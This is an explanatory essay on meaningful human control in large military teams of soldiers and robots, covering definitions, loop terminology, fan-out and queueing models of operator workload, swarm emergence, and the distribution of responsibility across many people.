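# Meaningful human control in large military networks of humans and robots

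## What meaningful human control is and how military human-robot teams grow

Meaningful human control means that people have the time, information and power to make the morally important decisions in a military operation, and machines only carry those decisions out. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator (the person who directs or supervises them). Researchers now apply it to unarmed robots as well. At the end of their 2023 book chapter, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and two colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO warn that they expect new challenges as teams of humans and machines grow larger and more interconnected. They call for continuing debate in academia, NATO and industry, and for "a watchful eye on emerging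 technologies and unexpected manifestations of control problems".

The chapter gives this warning only a few lines and does not test it. The researchers designed teams of three soldiers and five robots, and they do not say which problems they expect in bigger teams. But armed forces clearly intend to use robots in large numbers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the United States plans to put its scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, which should start work by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

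### Origin and definitions

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 through *Killer Robots*, a paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on limiting harm from weapons. The paper was a reply to the British government, whose ministers had told parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that going from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step", and that such an attack could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough. It asked for adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects; a positive action by a human operator to start the attack; and people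 who answer for the outcome.

Article 36 tied meaningful human control to "individual attacks", each of which may include several target objects. Its paper argued that control stops being meaningful when an autonomous weapon system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of target, context and effects. Others soon dropped the qualifying words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that without them the phrase could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or single attacks. Ten years after the Article 36 paper, *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), another TNO publication, still found no international consensus on a definition.

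Under van Diggelen and colleagues' definition of meaningful human control, people must be able to make all moral decisions, and machines must make none. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values, which include privacy, safety and freedom as well as life. Using an unarmed robot to search a house therefore involves moral decisions too, because someone has to weigh the residents' privacy against the safety of the neighbourhood. Deciding to do nothing or to pass the matter to somebody else also counts as a moral decision.

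The half about people requires that a person be given a task they can actually do. They need enough time, enough information and situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A self-driving car that suddenly hands a dangerous traffic situation to its driver does not meet this requirement. The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, in which the driver takes the blame for a fault in the design.

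The half about machines is harder to apply, because a machine may carry out a decision that people made earlier. A guided torpedo clearly does only that. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature is less obvious, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is less obvious still. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between these cases. Experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

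### Tracking and tracing

Two Delft philosophers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), approach the same problem through theories of free will in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin by observing that a person can take part in an attack without controlling much of it, for example by pressing a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people acting through machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

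Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of people and to the relevant facts around it. The test is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different. If an officer relies on a sensor system to learn whether children are present at a target, the system tracks that fact if it would report children when they were there and would not when they were absent. Its behaviour must also change when the officer's reasons change. Good results in trials do not prove that a system meets these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves.

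Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her to account for them. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as it does with a drunk driver who chose to start drinking. When several people and machines are involved, there are more steps to trace. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check that it will let him do his duty. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they failed him, responsibility may trace back to them.

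These accounts differ in how much human work a growing team requires. Article 36 calls for a human act for every attack, so the human work rises with the number of attacks. The TNO definition requires a human decision wherever values are at stake, though one decision taken in advance might cover many robots. Tracking and tracing do not require a separate human act or decision in each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the reasons a system tracks may be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator's. On their wording, one person with the right understanding could satisfy tracing for a hundred robots. The difficulty is that this person has to be in a position to foresee what the hundred robots may do together.

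The tracking test and the TNO definition also differ on what a machine may do. A machine that reliably responded to human reasons could pass the tracking test while choosing for itself among courses of action, which the TNO definition, read strictly, forbids. Van Diggelen and colleagues are themselves less strict elsewhere in the chapter. They write that if every value in a machine's moral model comes from people, one might argue that its decisions are indirectly under human control, and that this may be the only feasible way to control very capable machines in advance in complex settings.

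### Control before and during a mission

People exercise what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control before a moral problem arises, for example by setting limits when they plan a mission. They exercise real-time control when the problem arises, for example by taking over a robot. Prior control leaves time to deliberate, but planners have to guess at the circumstances, and their guesses get worse the further ahead they plan. Real-time control can draw on all the information about the current situation, provided it reaches the operator, who may have only seconds to use it.

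Their example is a drone that surveys an area by itself at low altitude, as the operation plan prescribes. Civilians turn up whom nobody expected. Under real-time control, an operator notices them in the drone's images and either keeps the drone low, for a thorough inspection, or sends it higher, to protect their privacy. Under prior control, someone settled the matter before take-off by forbidding low flight over civilians, and the drone keeps to the rule. (TNO draws such arrangements as "team design patterns", reusable templates for dividing tasks between people and machines.)

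Real-time control here needs an operator who is watching the drone and knows enough to take over. With the rule, nobody has to watch during the flight, which makes it attractive to anyone operating a hundred drones. But the rule works only if the drone's software recognises civilians, and it makes no exception for cases the planner did not foresee, such as injured civilians whom a low pass would help rescuers find. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, making as many moral decisions as possible during planning and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

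An invented scenario in the paper by Elands and colleagues illustrates what happens when half of the mixture fails. Dozens of small drones armed with grenades are flying towards a United Nations compound as refugees approach it on foot. The commander uses video from her own drone to avoid shooting down attackers above the refugees. When the video disappears, she can keep firing blind, cease fire, or switch the counter-drone system to fully automatic. The system is designed not to shoot at drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. She chooses automatic, and from then on the refugees' safety depends on the designers' prior control and on her judgement that it is good enough.

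Officials usually describe such arrangements by a person's place in a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains how the terms fit the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- With a human on the loop, the operator can monitor the weapon's engagements and halt them.
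- With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

Elands and colleagues add a human "before the loop" for cases such as saturation attacks, in which too many weapons arrive at once for anyone to decide about each. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service stresses can differ between weapons and situations. The directive does not require manual control in any of these cases.

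The loop terms are convenient, but they give little information about the quality of control. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that it may be time to drop them, because they falsely imply continuous human oversight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which a brigade launches a swarm, a group of robots that coordinate among themselves, against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. An operator selected the target group, so a human was nominally in the loop, but that decision is now out of date, and the directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may hunt single tanks across the area.

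The human's place in the loop also depends on more than the hardware. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission by themselves, according to Just Security, and the company has marketed them with an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement. An army can easily keep such a rule with a few drones, but with a great many it would have to find enough operators or relax the rule.

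### Three kinds of growth

Armed forces have at least three reasons to want machines that act without constant steering, according to van Diggelen and colleagues. Radio links can fail indoors, in tunnels or when an enemy jams them. Some events, such as cyber operations or defence against hypersonic missiles, move too fast for remote control. And there may be too many robots to give each its own operator. Each of these is also an obstacle to real-time control, since an operator cannot step in over a dead link, within a few milliseconds, or in fifty places at once. A large network in a real war could face all three together, and would then have to rely on prior control.

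Number is thus only part of the matter, and the word "scaling" covers several changes that need not happen together.

A team can grow by having more robots per person, as when three soldiers get 100 robots instead of five. The soldiers' attention then runs short, and their workload (the mental and physical demand a task places on a person) rises. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) puts high cognitive demands on operators first among the obstacles to controlling military swarms. Better interfaces or more autonomy might reduce these demands, but more autonomy also makes it harder to say that the machines make no morally significant decisions.

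A team can also grow in the number of people who share authority over the same robots. This is the obvious way to relieve overloaded operators, but with many contributors it can be hard or impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Military command has never had a single moral decision maker. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind a use of force into 24 stages, from the political choice to go to war to the attack itself. Theories of control don't always account for all these people. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, found it striking that a 2022 framework for autonomous weapons by the legal scholar Kwik included no human agent besides the operator, although many other people influence the weapon in practice.

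Finally, the machines can become more connected while the numbers of people and robots stay the same, as when five robots that each report to a soldier start to exchange data and adjust to one another. UNIDIR (2020) defines a swarm as robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Such coordination can produce emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that nobody instructed any single member to produce. Verbruggen counts the inherent unpredictability of certain swarms as a challenge separate from the operator's mental load, and *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* relays the concern that interactions within or between swarms raise the risk of unpredictable events and so of escalation. Connections can also join different types of machine. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds,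 selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, much of the autonomy is in the links between machines, so an operator who watches a single drone will not see it.

In a TNO scenario, Van Diggelen and colleagues imagined a mission in a fictitious country, Maresland, where an explosion has wrecked a block of flats and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another covertly gathers intelligence on possible perpetrators. Each team has three soldiers on foot and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. The robots carry cameras, heat sensors and microphones, and can navigate without continuous supervision. Suppose one such team grew to 30 soldiers and 100 robots.

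| | 3 soldiers, 5 robots | 30 soldiers, 100 robots | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots per soldier | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2 times |
| Possible pairs of soldiers | 3 | 435 | 145 times |
| Possible pairs of robots | 10 | 4,950 | 495 times |

The pair counts are maximums. A chain of command exists partly so that 435 pairs of soldiers do not all have to agree, and engineers can limit which robots exchange data. Even so, the potential for confusion among people and for interaction among machines grows far more than the ratio of robots to people, which only doubles here.

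Suppose one robot's software mistakes a resident carrying a gas bottle for a bomber and passes the classification on. Twenty robots stop searching for victims and close in on his flat. A soldier supervising three or four of them may see only that those robots have changed course. Several other soldiers could call the robots back, but each may assume that a colleague ordered the move. The diversion reduces a victim's chance of rescue so that the robots can search a resident's home. This is a moral decision by the TNO definition, but none of the 30 soldiers made it.

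## Mathematical models of how many robots people can control

A soldier who supervises three or four robots has to divide her attention among them. Engineers have a simple formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. It needs only two measurements, neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then has to spend on it to bring it back up to standard.

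Suppose a search robot works well by itself for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. Once the operator has helped it, she has 300 seconds before it needs her again, which is enough to help ten other robots for 30 seconds each. Together with the first robot, that makes 11:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 300 / 30 + 1 = 11

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, derived fan-out from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. In the example, each robot takes up 30 seconds out of every 330, or one eleventh, so 11 robots take up all of the operator's time. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues explained the "plus one" and stated the conditions. The robots must be identical, and one robot's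 performance must not depend on another's.

For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues replaced the formula with a test that requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. One robot that needs frequent attention can therefore limit the size of the whole team. If one of the 11 robots can be left for only 60 seconds, the operator has time for just two others between visits to it, so the test allows a team of three. The operator could control more by returning to that robot between visits to the others, but still only eight in all.

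The fan-out also depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. A lower standard lengthens the neglect time and so raises the fan-out, even if neither the robot nor the operator has improved. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down has the same effect, because a slower robot takes longer to run into trouble.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with 18 simulated robots searching a maze. Groups of eight people raced each other for prize money, because some earlier paid volunteers had not tried very hard. In the more cluttered mazes, people kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots active at once, 2.9 of those that could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 of those that could plan a way round them. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. All the robots had the same controls, so each should have needed about the same amount of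 attention, and the calculated values did not differ significantly.

The formula fit less well at the extremes. When people could barely keep one robot going, the calculated attention per robot changed, apparently because they spent their time giving commands rather than planning. The more robots they had active, the more time they seemed to spend choosing which one to help next and remembering what it had been doing, so interaction time grows with the number of robots, whereas the formula treats it as fixed. Neglect time came out too long when it was measured without a user present, because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it.

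### Waiting time

The basic formula has a perfectly punctual operator, who turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that robots spend waiting. If each robot in the example loses 30 seconds this way, the fan-out drops from 11 to 6:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 300 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 6

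A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays in a simulated attack on enemy air defences, in which 12 people each supervised four drones. A robot also waits while the operator works out what to do, but they counted that as interaction time. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including waiting lowered their estimates of how many drones a person could handle by between 36% and 67%.

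The smallest drop, 36%, came with the most automated system, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. A less automated version warned operators of upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. But operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and their estimated capacity fell below the four drones they were controlling.

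Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The formula also counts some time twice. While one drone waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula counts those seconds as both work and waiting. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit rather than a prediction. But time lost to unnoticed problems really is lost, and of the delays, this one matters most for moral decisions, because operators cannot make a decision about a problem they haven't noticed.

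A simpler reason not to plan for 11 robots is that the operator in the example would be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The operator is busy 64% of the time with seven robots and 73% with eight. The fan-out for the same robot is therefore 11, 7 or 6, depending on what one assumes about the person. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) measured workload as swarms grew and shrank. They consider a universal figure impractical because the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

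### Moral decisions as a queue

We can learn little about moral decisions from fan-out. Its standard of performance is usually something like speed or area searched, and a drone can fully meet that standard while flying low over civilians. Moral problems also arise irregularly, so there may be several at once and then none for half an hour.

A queue is a better model for this. *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, by Sycara and Lewis, describes robots that detect when they need help and ask for it. The operator handles their requests one at a time, and queueing theory gives the waiting times.

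Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 robots together raise 120 moral questions an hour, such as whether to enter an occupied house, and that a person needs a minute on average to judge each one. Two people working full time could provide exactly the 120 minutes of work needed each hour. But their backlog would still tend to grow without limit over time, because questions arrive unevenly and the people can't use their idle minutes to answer questions that haven't arrived yet.

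With a third person, the standard formula for such queues gives a 4 in 9 chance that a question has to wait. The mean wait is that chance divided by the team's spare capacity. Three people can judge three questions a minute and two arrive, so the spare capacity is one a minute and the mean wait is 4/9 of a minute, or about 27 seconds. Adding a fourth person lowers the chance of waiting to about 17% and doubles the spare capacity, which cuts the mean wait to about 5 seconds.

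| People | Mean time per judgement | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 seconds | 100% | grows without limit |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 67% | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 60 seconds | 50% | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 20 seconds | 67% | 40 seconds |

These figures rest on several assumptions. Questions arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. The time a person takes to judge a question follows an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. People take the questions in order of arrival, any of them can answer any question, and nobody tires. The most important assumption is that the robots recognise every moral question and ask it. Cummings and Mitchell's results suggest that people would be poor at catching the questions the robots miss.

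The mean also doesn't show how many waits are long. With three people, about one question in six, or some 20 an hour, waits more than a minute. A wait that long may be harmless for a robot standing at a door, but not for one following a suspect into a crowd.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of faster judgements. If two people halve the time they spend judging each question, a backlog they could not clear becomes a mean wait of 10 seconds. One person could keep up by spending 20 seconds on each question. But a team can have almost no queue because its members answer without thinking. The TNO definition of meaningful human control requires enough time to decide, and half a minute may be too little to weigh a family's privacy against the safety of a neighbourhood.

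Rushing may not even shorten the queue. Sycara and Lewis note that an operator who spends longer on a robot can leave it alone for longer afterwards, but the other robots have to wait. Suppose the two people judge in 30 seconds, but half of their answers, including those to repeated questions, are so poor that the robot has to ask again. The number of questions then doubles to 240 an hour, which takes 120 minutes of work, as much as before they rushed.

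The order in which people answer robots' questions also matters. Sycara and Lewis tested ways of presenting robots' requests to an operator. One was to put the quickest jobs first, which gets the most jobs done in a given time. On most of their measures, this did better than showing requests one by one in order of arrival. The rule makes sense for stuck robots, but if it were applied to moral questions, the hardest ones would wait longest.

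In this model, waits get shorter as the network grows, as long as the number of people grows in proportion to the number of robots. Going from 100 robots and three people to 200 robots and six people cuts the mean wait from 27 seconds to about 9, because it is rarer for all six people to be busy at once. But this works only if anyone can answer questions from any robot. If three people each answer for a third of the 100 robots, the mean wait is two minutes. Armies tend to assign robots to particular soldiers because those soldiers know the situation. Someone who takes a question from an unfamiliar robot has to learn the situation first, and the model does not include the time this takes.

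### Links and commands

The fan-out and queue models both treat robots as separate, but robots in a network are linked. A team of n members, counting both soldiers and robots, has n × (n − 1) / 2 possible links. TNO's team of three soldiers and five robots has 28. A team of 30 soldiers and 100 robots is about 16 times as large but has 8,385 possible links, about 300 times as many.

But in a simulation of 40 robots discussed below, each robot adjusted its distance only to its five nearest neighbours, so at most 200 of the 780 possible pairs were in use. Under such a rule, the number of links in use grows only in proportion to the number of robots. Designers can therefore treat the number of possible links as a warning about what they have to rule out, but they cannot use it to predict how often something will go wrong.

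How much work the links make for people depends on who has to manage them. Sycara and Lewis sort commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, much as computer scientists sort algorithms:

- Effort stays constant if one action commands any number of robots, as when an operator draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves.
- Effort grows in proportion if each robot needs its own decision. Approving targets is one of their examples.
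- Effort grows faster than the number of robots if the operator has to coordinate them herself. When two robots push a box and one gets ahead, she must correct the other, and then the first needs her again.

The decisions that matter most for human control thus fall in the proportional group. A later survey, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), also puts the authorisation of weapons release in this group. If every attack requires a human act, as Article 36 demands, the only ways to keep up as the number of robots grows are to find more people or to let each approval cover more.

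Engineers prefer the operator's effort to stay constant as the number of robots grows. They call a command scale-invariant if it addresses the group rather than its members, and so doesn't change with the group's size. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues built a touchscreen interface on which the operator paints areas to explore in blue and areas to avoid in green (*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, 2022). Every robot receives the whole picture and plans its own route, taking into account where the other robots have already been, so that the swarm's time in each area is proportional to the importance the operator gave it. No robot has its own area, so nobody has to reassign areas when a robot breaks down. The operator can do something else while the robots work, or redraw the picture at any time.

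The researchers ran this with up to 50 simulated robots, and with a smaller team of real ones during an American military swarm programme. The operator draws the same thing however many robots there are, so marking a green area around a hospital takes the same few seconds for five robots or fifty. In the TNO chapter's terms, this is prior control.

But the number of moral questions an operator is responsible for grows in proportion to the swarm, even when the number of commands stays constant. If 50 robots search a town, they will probably come across more civilians than five would, and each encounter may raise a question that the operator's drawing on the map did not settle. Scale-invariant commands solve the problem only as far as the operator can foresee these questions and express the answers as areas on the map.

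They also encourage displays that leave out the individual robots. Kolling and colleagues report an experiment in which people steered a swarm about as well when they saw only its centre and average direction as when they saw every robot. But the swarm's centre and average direction do not show which robot is hovering over a school. Hunt and colleagues add that operators often still need access to single robots, for instance to diagnose faults.

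In practice, operators rarely treat a swarm as a single unit for long. Kolling and colleagues found that studies of complicated missions commonly divided the swarm into sub-swarms with different tasks. If the sub-swarms are independent, each behaves like one large robot, and the fan-out formula applies again with sub-swarms in place of robots. If they interfere with each other, the operator has to coordinate them, and her effort again grows faster than the number of sub-swarms.

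### When stepping in does harm

A swarm can perform better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after giving an order. The robots need time to settle, and a second order that comes too soon reaches them while they are still disorganized. Researchers call this effect neglect benevolence. Neglect time, by contrast, is based on the idea that robots' performance declines while nobody attends to them.

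*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 21 people steered 40 simulated robots in search of hidden targets. Each robot received the ordered direction with a random error, then corrected it by repeatedly averaging its direction with those of its neighbours, until the robots that were in contact moved the same way. Every new order brought the errors back. Because a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together, a scattered swarm was of little use.

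In one condition, orders took ten seconds to reach the swarm and the picture took ten seconds to come back. People then gave about 18 orders on average, compared with 28 without the delay, and the swarm held together better. The better cohesion supports neglect benevolence. The result for the mission as a whole was less clear, because people without the delay found more targets (20 out of 40 on average, against 17). A delay also does harm, and the experiment did not separate that harm from the benefit of fewer orders.

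Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems, in which the robots' rates of change depend linearly on their positions. They also gave a method for calculating the best time to give an order. For example, an operator may want a swarm to form a new shape while it is still forming another. If the first manoeuvre is moving the robots towards the positions they need for the second, the swarm can finish the new shape sooner when the operator waits to give the order. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, found that people learned to approximate the best timing and that suitable displays helped.

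This is a problem for meaningful human control, because real-time control assumes that a person who sees a moral problem can improve matters by stepping in at once. An operator who immediately orders a swarm away from a group of refugees may split it and leave some of the robots behind, but if she waits for it to settle, it stays over the refugees for longer. The calculations don't resolve this dilemma, because they find the moment when an order would get the swarm into its new formation soonest, not the moment when it would do the least harm. Some orders avoid the dilemma. Walker and colleagues also gave people a stop command, which switched off the robots' motors. A robot on the ground can obey it without information from its neighbours, but designers have to find another way to stop a drone safely in the air.

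To judge when to step in, an operator has to predict what the swarm will do next, and emergent behaviour makes that hard. Kolling and colleagues describe a well-known model of animal groups whose only settings are the three distances at which each member moves away from its neighbours, lines up with them or moves towards them. Depending on these distances and on where the members start, the same rules produce a loose cluster, a rotating ring or either of two forms of parallel travel. Because no rule specifies a ring, someone who had read the whole program could still fail to predict one.

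Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, note that people usually find out what such a system will do by simulating it. They also argue that emergence depends on what the observer sees and knows. Their example is six robots circling at equal distances. An outside observer can't tell whether each robot is following a preprogrammed path or chasing the one in front. An operator who has only watched them circle therefore doesn't know what the other five will do if one breaks down. They will carry on as before if their paths are fixed, but will have to rearrange themselves if they are chasing each other.

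Simulation helps people predict what robots will do, but only in situations that someone thought to simulate. A test with eight robots may not reveal what 100 will do, even under identical rules. Practice also helps a little. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people chose which of two behaviours would spread a swarm more widely through a cluttered space. Over 50 attempts, they improved from 60% to 80% correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. The difficulty of prediction bears directly on tracing, which requires at least one person who understands what the system can do.

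Designers could avoid the problem by scripting every movement, as in a drone light show. Vega and Nowzari suggest that a system without such emergence is likely to be inflexible, and flexibility is much of the reason for using a swarm in unknown terrain. They would combine swarms whose behaviour is reproducible with top-down guidance, as a sheepdog guides a flock. They write that nobody has yet engineered a comparable system.

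### What the models leave out

None of these models measures whether a decision was a good one. The queueing model treats a question as finished once someone has answered it, however carelessly. Fan-out includes a standard for the robot's performance but not for the operator's judgement. A modeller could set a higher standard by lengthening the interaction time, but would first have to specify how long a good life-or-death decision takes. The models can therefore show that control is impossible, as in the example of the two people who never catch up, but not that it is meaningful.

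They also assume that problems arise one at a time. Identical robots run identical software, so a fault in one probably affects all of them. Suppose an update makes all 100 robots mistake gas bottles for bombs, and each asks what to do in the same minute. The three people who normally keep the wait at 27 seconds now have 100 extra questions. They can answer three a minute while two ordinary ones keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by one a minute and takes about 100 minutes to clear. One such incident would hardly change the monthly average. It could be worse if the update also made the robots confident, because then they would not ask at all and the queue would look normal. Meyer and colleagues' swarm copes well with the loss of robots because the others fill the gaps, but this does not help when all the robots share an error.

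Finally, an enemy can influence when the robots' questions arrive, so it is unrealistic to model the arrivals as random. The three people in the example can absorb only one more question a minute before their backlog grows without limit. An opponent who learns what triggers the questions could add that many with a few decoys, and would do so just before an attack. He could also launch rockets from the green area around the hospital once he notices that the robots avoid it, or keep provoking the operator into changing her orders until the swarm breaks up.

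## Conceptual studies of responsibility and command in large teams

In the queueing model, it makes no difference who answers a robot's question or who wrote the rule that stopped a robot from asking, but an investigator who has to explain a civilian's death needs to know both. Researchers have studied this kind of responsibility mostly through argument and invented scenarios, which can show what a form of control demands of people but not how often people meet those demands.

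### Many hands

In the problem of many hands, everyone who contributed to a harm may have an excuse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) lists the excuses that become available when AI is involved, all of which may be true. The designers can say that they built only an early framework, the testers that the system met every requirement, the managers that they relied on expert advice, and the operator that the system acted by itself.

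Longo borrows a distinction between four gaps in responsibility that this can leave. There may be nobody it is fair to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no public body that explains it to citizens, and nobody who was aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. Meaningful human control is about the last gap. A court can close the gap in blame by convicting a commander, but by then it is too late to prevent the harm.

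Many people contributed to military decisions long before armies had robots. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), an infographic for UNIDIR, shows how strategic, operational and tactical decisions influence one another. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite its 24-stage chain and liken it to an iceberg because outsiders see only the last few stages. Longo cites an earlier finding by Ekelhof that nobody has full control at any point in the targeting process, even when the weapons are not autonomous.

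A long chain is therefore normal in military operations, and it has the same 24 stages for five robots as for a hundred. More robots mean more decisions at the bottom of the chain and, if more soldiers join, more people making them in parallel.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that autonomy leaves no gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of a system. They are right that human decisions are among the causes, but Longo cites stricter conditions for effective oversight: a person needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. There may be nobody in the chain who meets them all. For example, a programmer may know that the software confuses gas bottles with bombs but have no say in where the army uses it, while the commander who has a say doesn't know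 about the fault.

Whether extra people make this worse depends on how they divide the work. In an invented example, one attentive soldier misses 20% of a robot's mistakes. Three soldiers who watch the same robot independently and just as attentively would together miss fewer than 1%. But if each relies on the other two and misses 60%, together they miss 22%, slightly more than the one soldier alone. A commander can avoid this by making one named person responsible for each robot at any moment, so the problem comes from how the team is organised rather than from its size. The rule is harder to keep in a large team, though, because robots that move between squads need a new person each time, and at each handover both soldiers may think the other is watching.

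### The moral crumple zone

A moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure she could not have prevented, can arise in a team as small as one driver and one self-driving car.

The danger grows with the number of robots per person. In the queueing example, one person could keep up with 120 moral questions an hour only by spending 20 seconds on each. If one of her answers leads to a death, the log will record her approval, but it may not record that she had only 20 seconds and a blurred picture. Doubling the soldiers along with the robots would leave each soldier about as exposed as before, but armies want swarms partly because they need fewer people per robot.

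Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe a feedback loop that can arise when an operator rarely has to act. She loses skill and attention, and comes to trust the system too much. When she then fails to intervene properly, her organisation may conclude that it needs more automation, which leaves her even less to do. Longo also relays a warning that rules requiring a human in the loop may encourage people to approve whatever the machine proposes, and that they shift responsibility from designers and institutions to the front line.

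Good organisation can prevent unfair blame. Longo finds it useful for reviewers to distinguish overload or lack of skill from deliberate violations, and both from reasonable disagreement about the rules. Clearing an operator of blame for a death is fair if neither she nor anyone else had time to prevent it, but doing so doesn't give anyone control of the system.

### Five ways to divide moral decisions

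TNO's team design patterns are attempts to arrange the work so that this does not happen. Five of the patterns in van Diggelen and colleagues' chapter leave the moral decisions to people:

| Pattern | Before the mission | During the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | People give the robot its ordinary task | A person watches for moral problems and takes over when one arises |
| Prior control by one person | One person sets limits | The robot keeps to them |
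| Prior control by several people | Several people set limits | The robot keeps to all of them |
| Prior plus last-moment control | People set limits | A person makes the final decision when the moment comes |
| Moral flagging | People give the robot its ordinary task | The robot's software recognises a moral problem and hands it to a person |

The researchers did not choose any of these types of control for their own team of three soldiers and five robots, so one can only reason about how each would work with 30 soldiers and 100 robots. A follow-up paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), helps by specifying what each type requires of a person's mind. The figures in the rest of this discussion are invented.

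**Human takeover** requires situation awareness and a person who is free to act. Suppose each robot needs someone to take over for six minutes of every hour, at random times. When a soldier with two robots is busy with one, there is a 10% chance that the other needs her too. The chance that at least one other robot needs her rises to 27% with four robots and 61% with ten. In the enlarged team, each soldier has three or four robots, so takeover would be difficult but might still work, provided she notices the problem. She is also on foot in a damaged building and has to think about her own safety.

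The 2025 paper allows each member of a group to know only part of the situation as long as the group as a whole knows all of it, so soldiers could share the monitoring. Its example is the Reaper drone, whose pilot and sensor operator often work with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. At four people per aircraft, a hundred aircraft would need 400 people, but armies want swarms to reduce the number of people needed.

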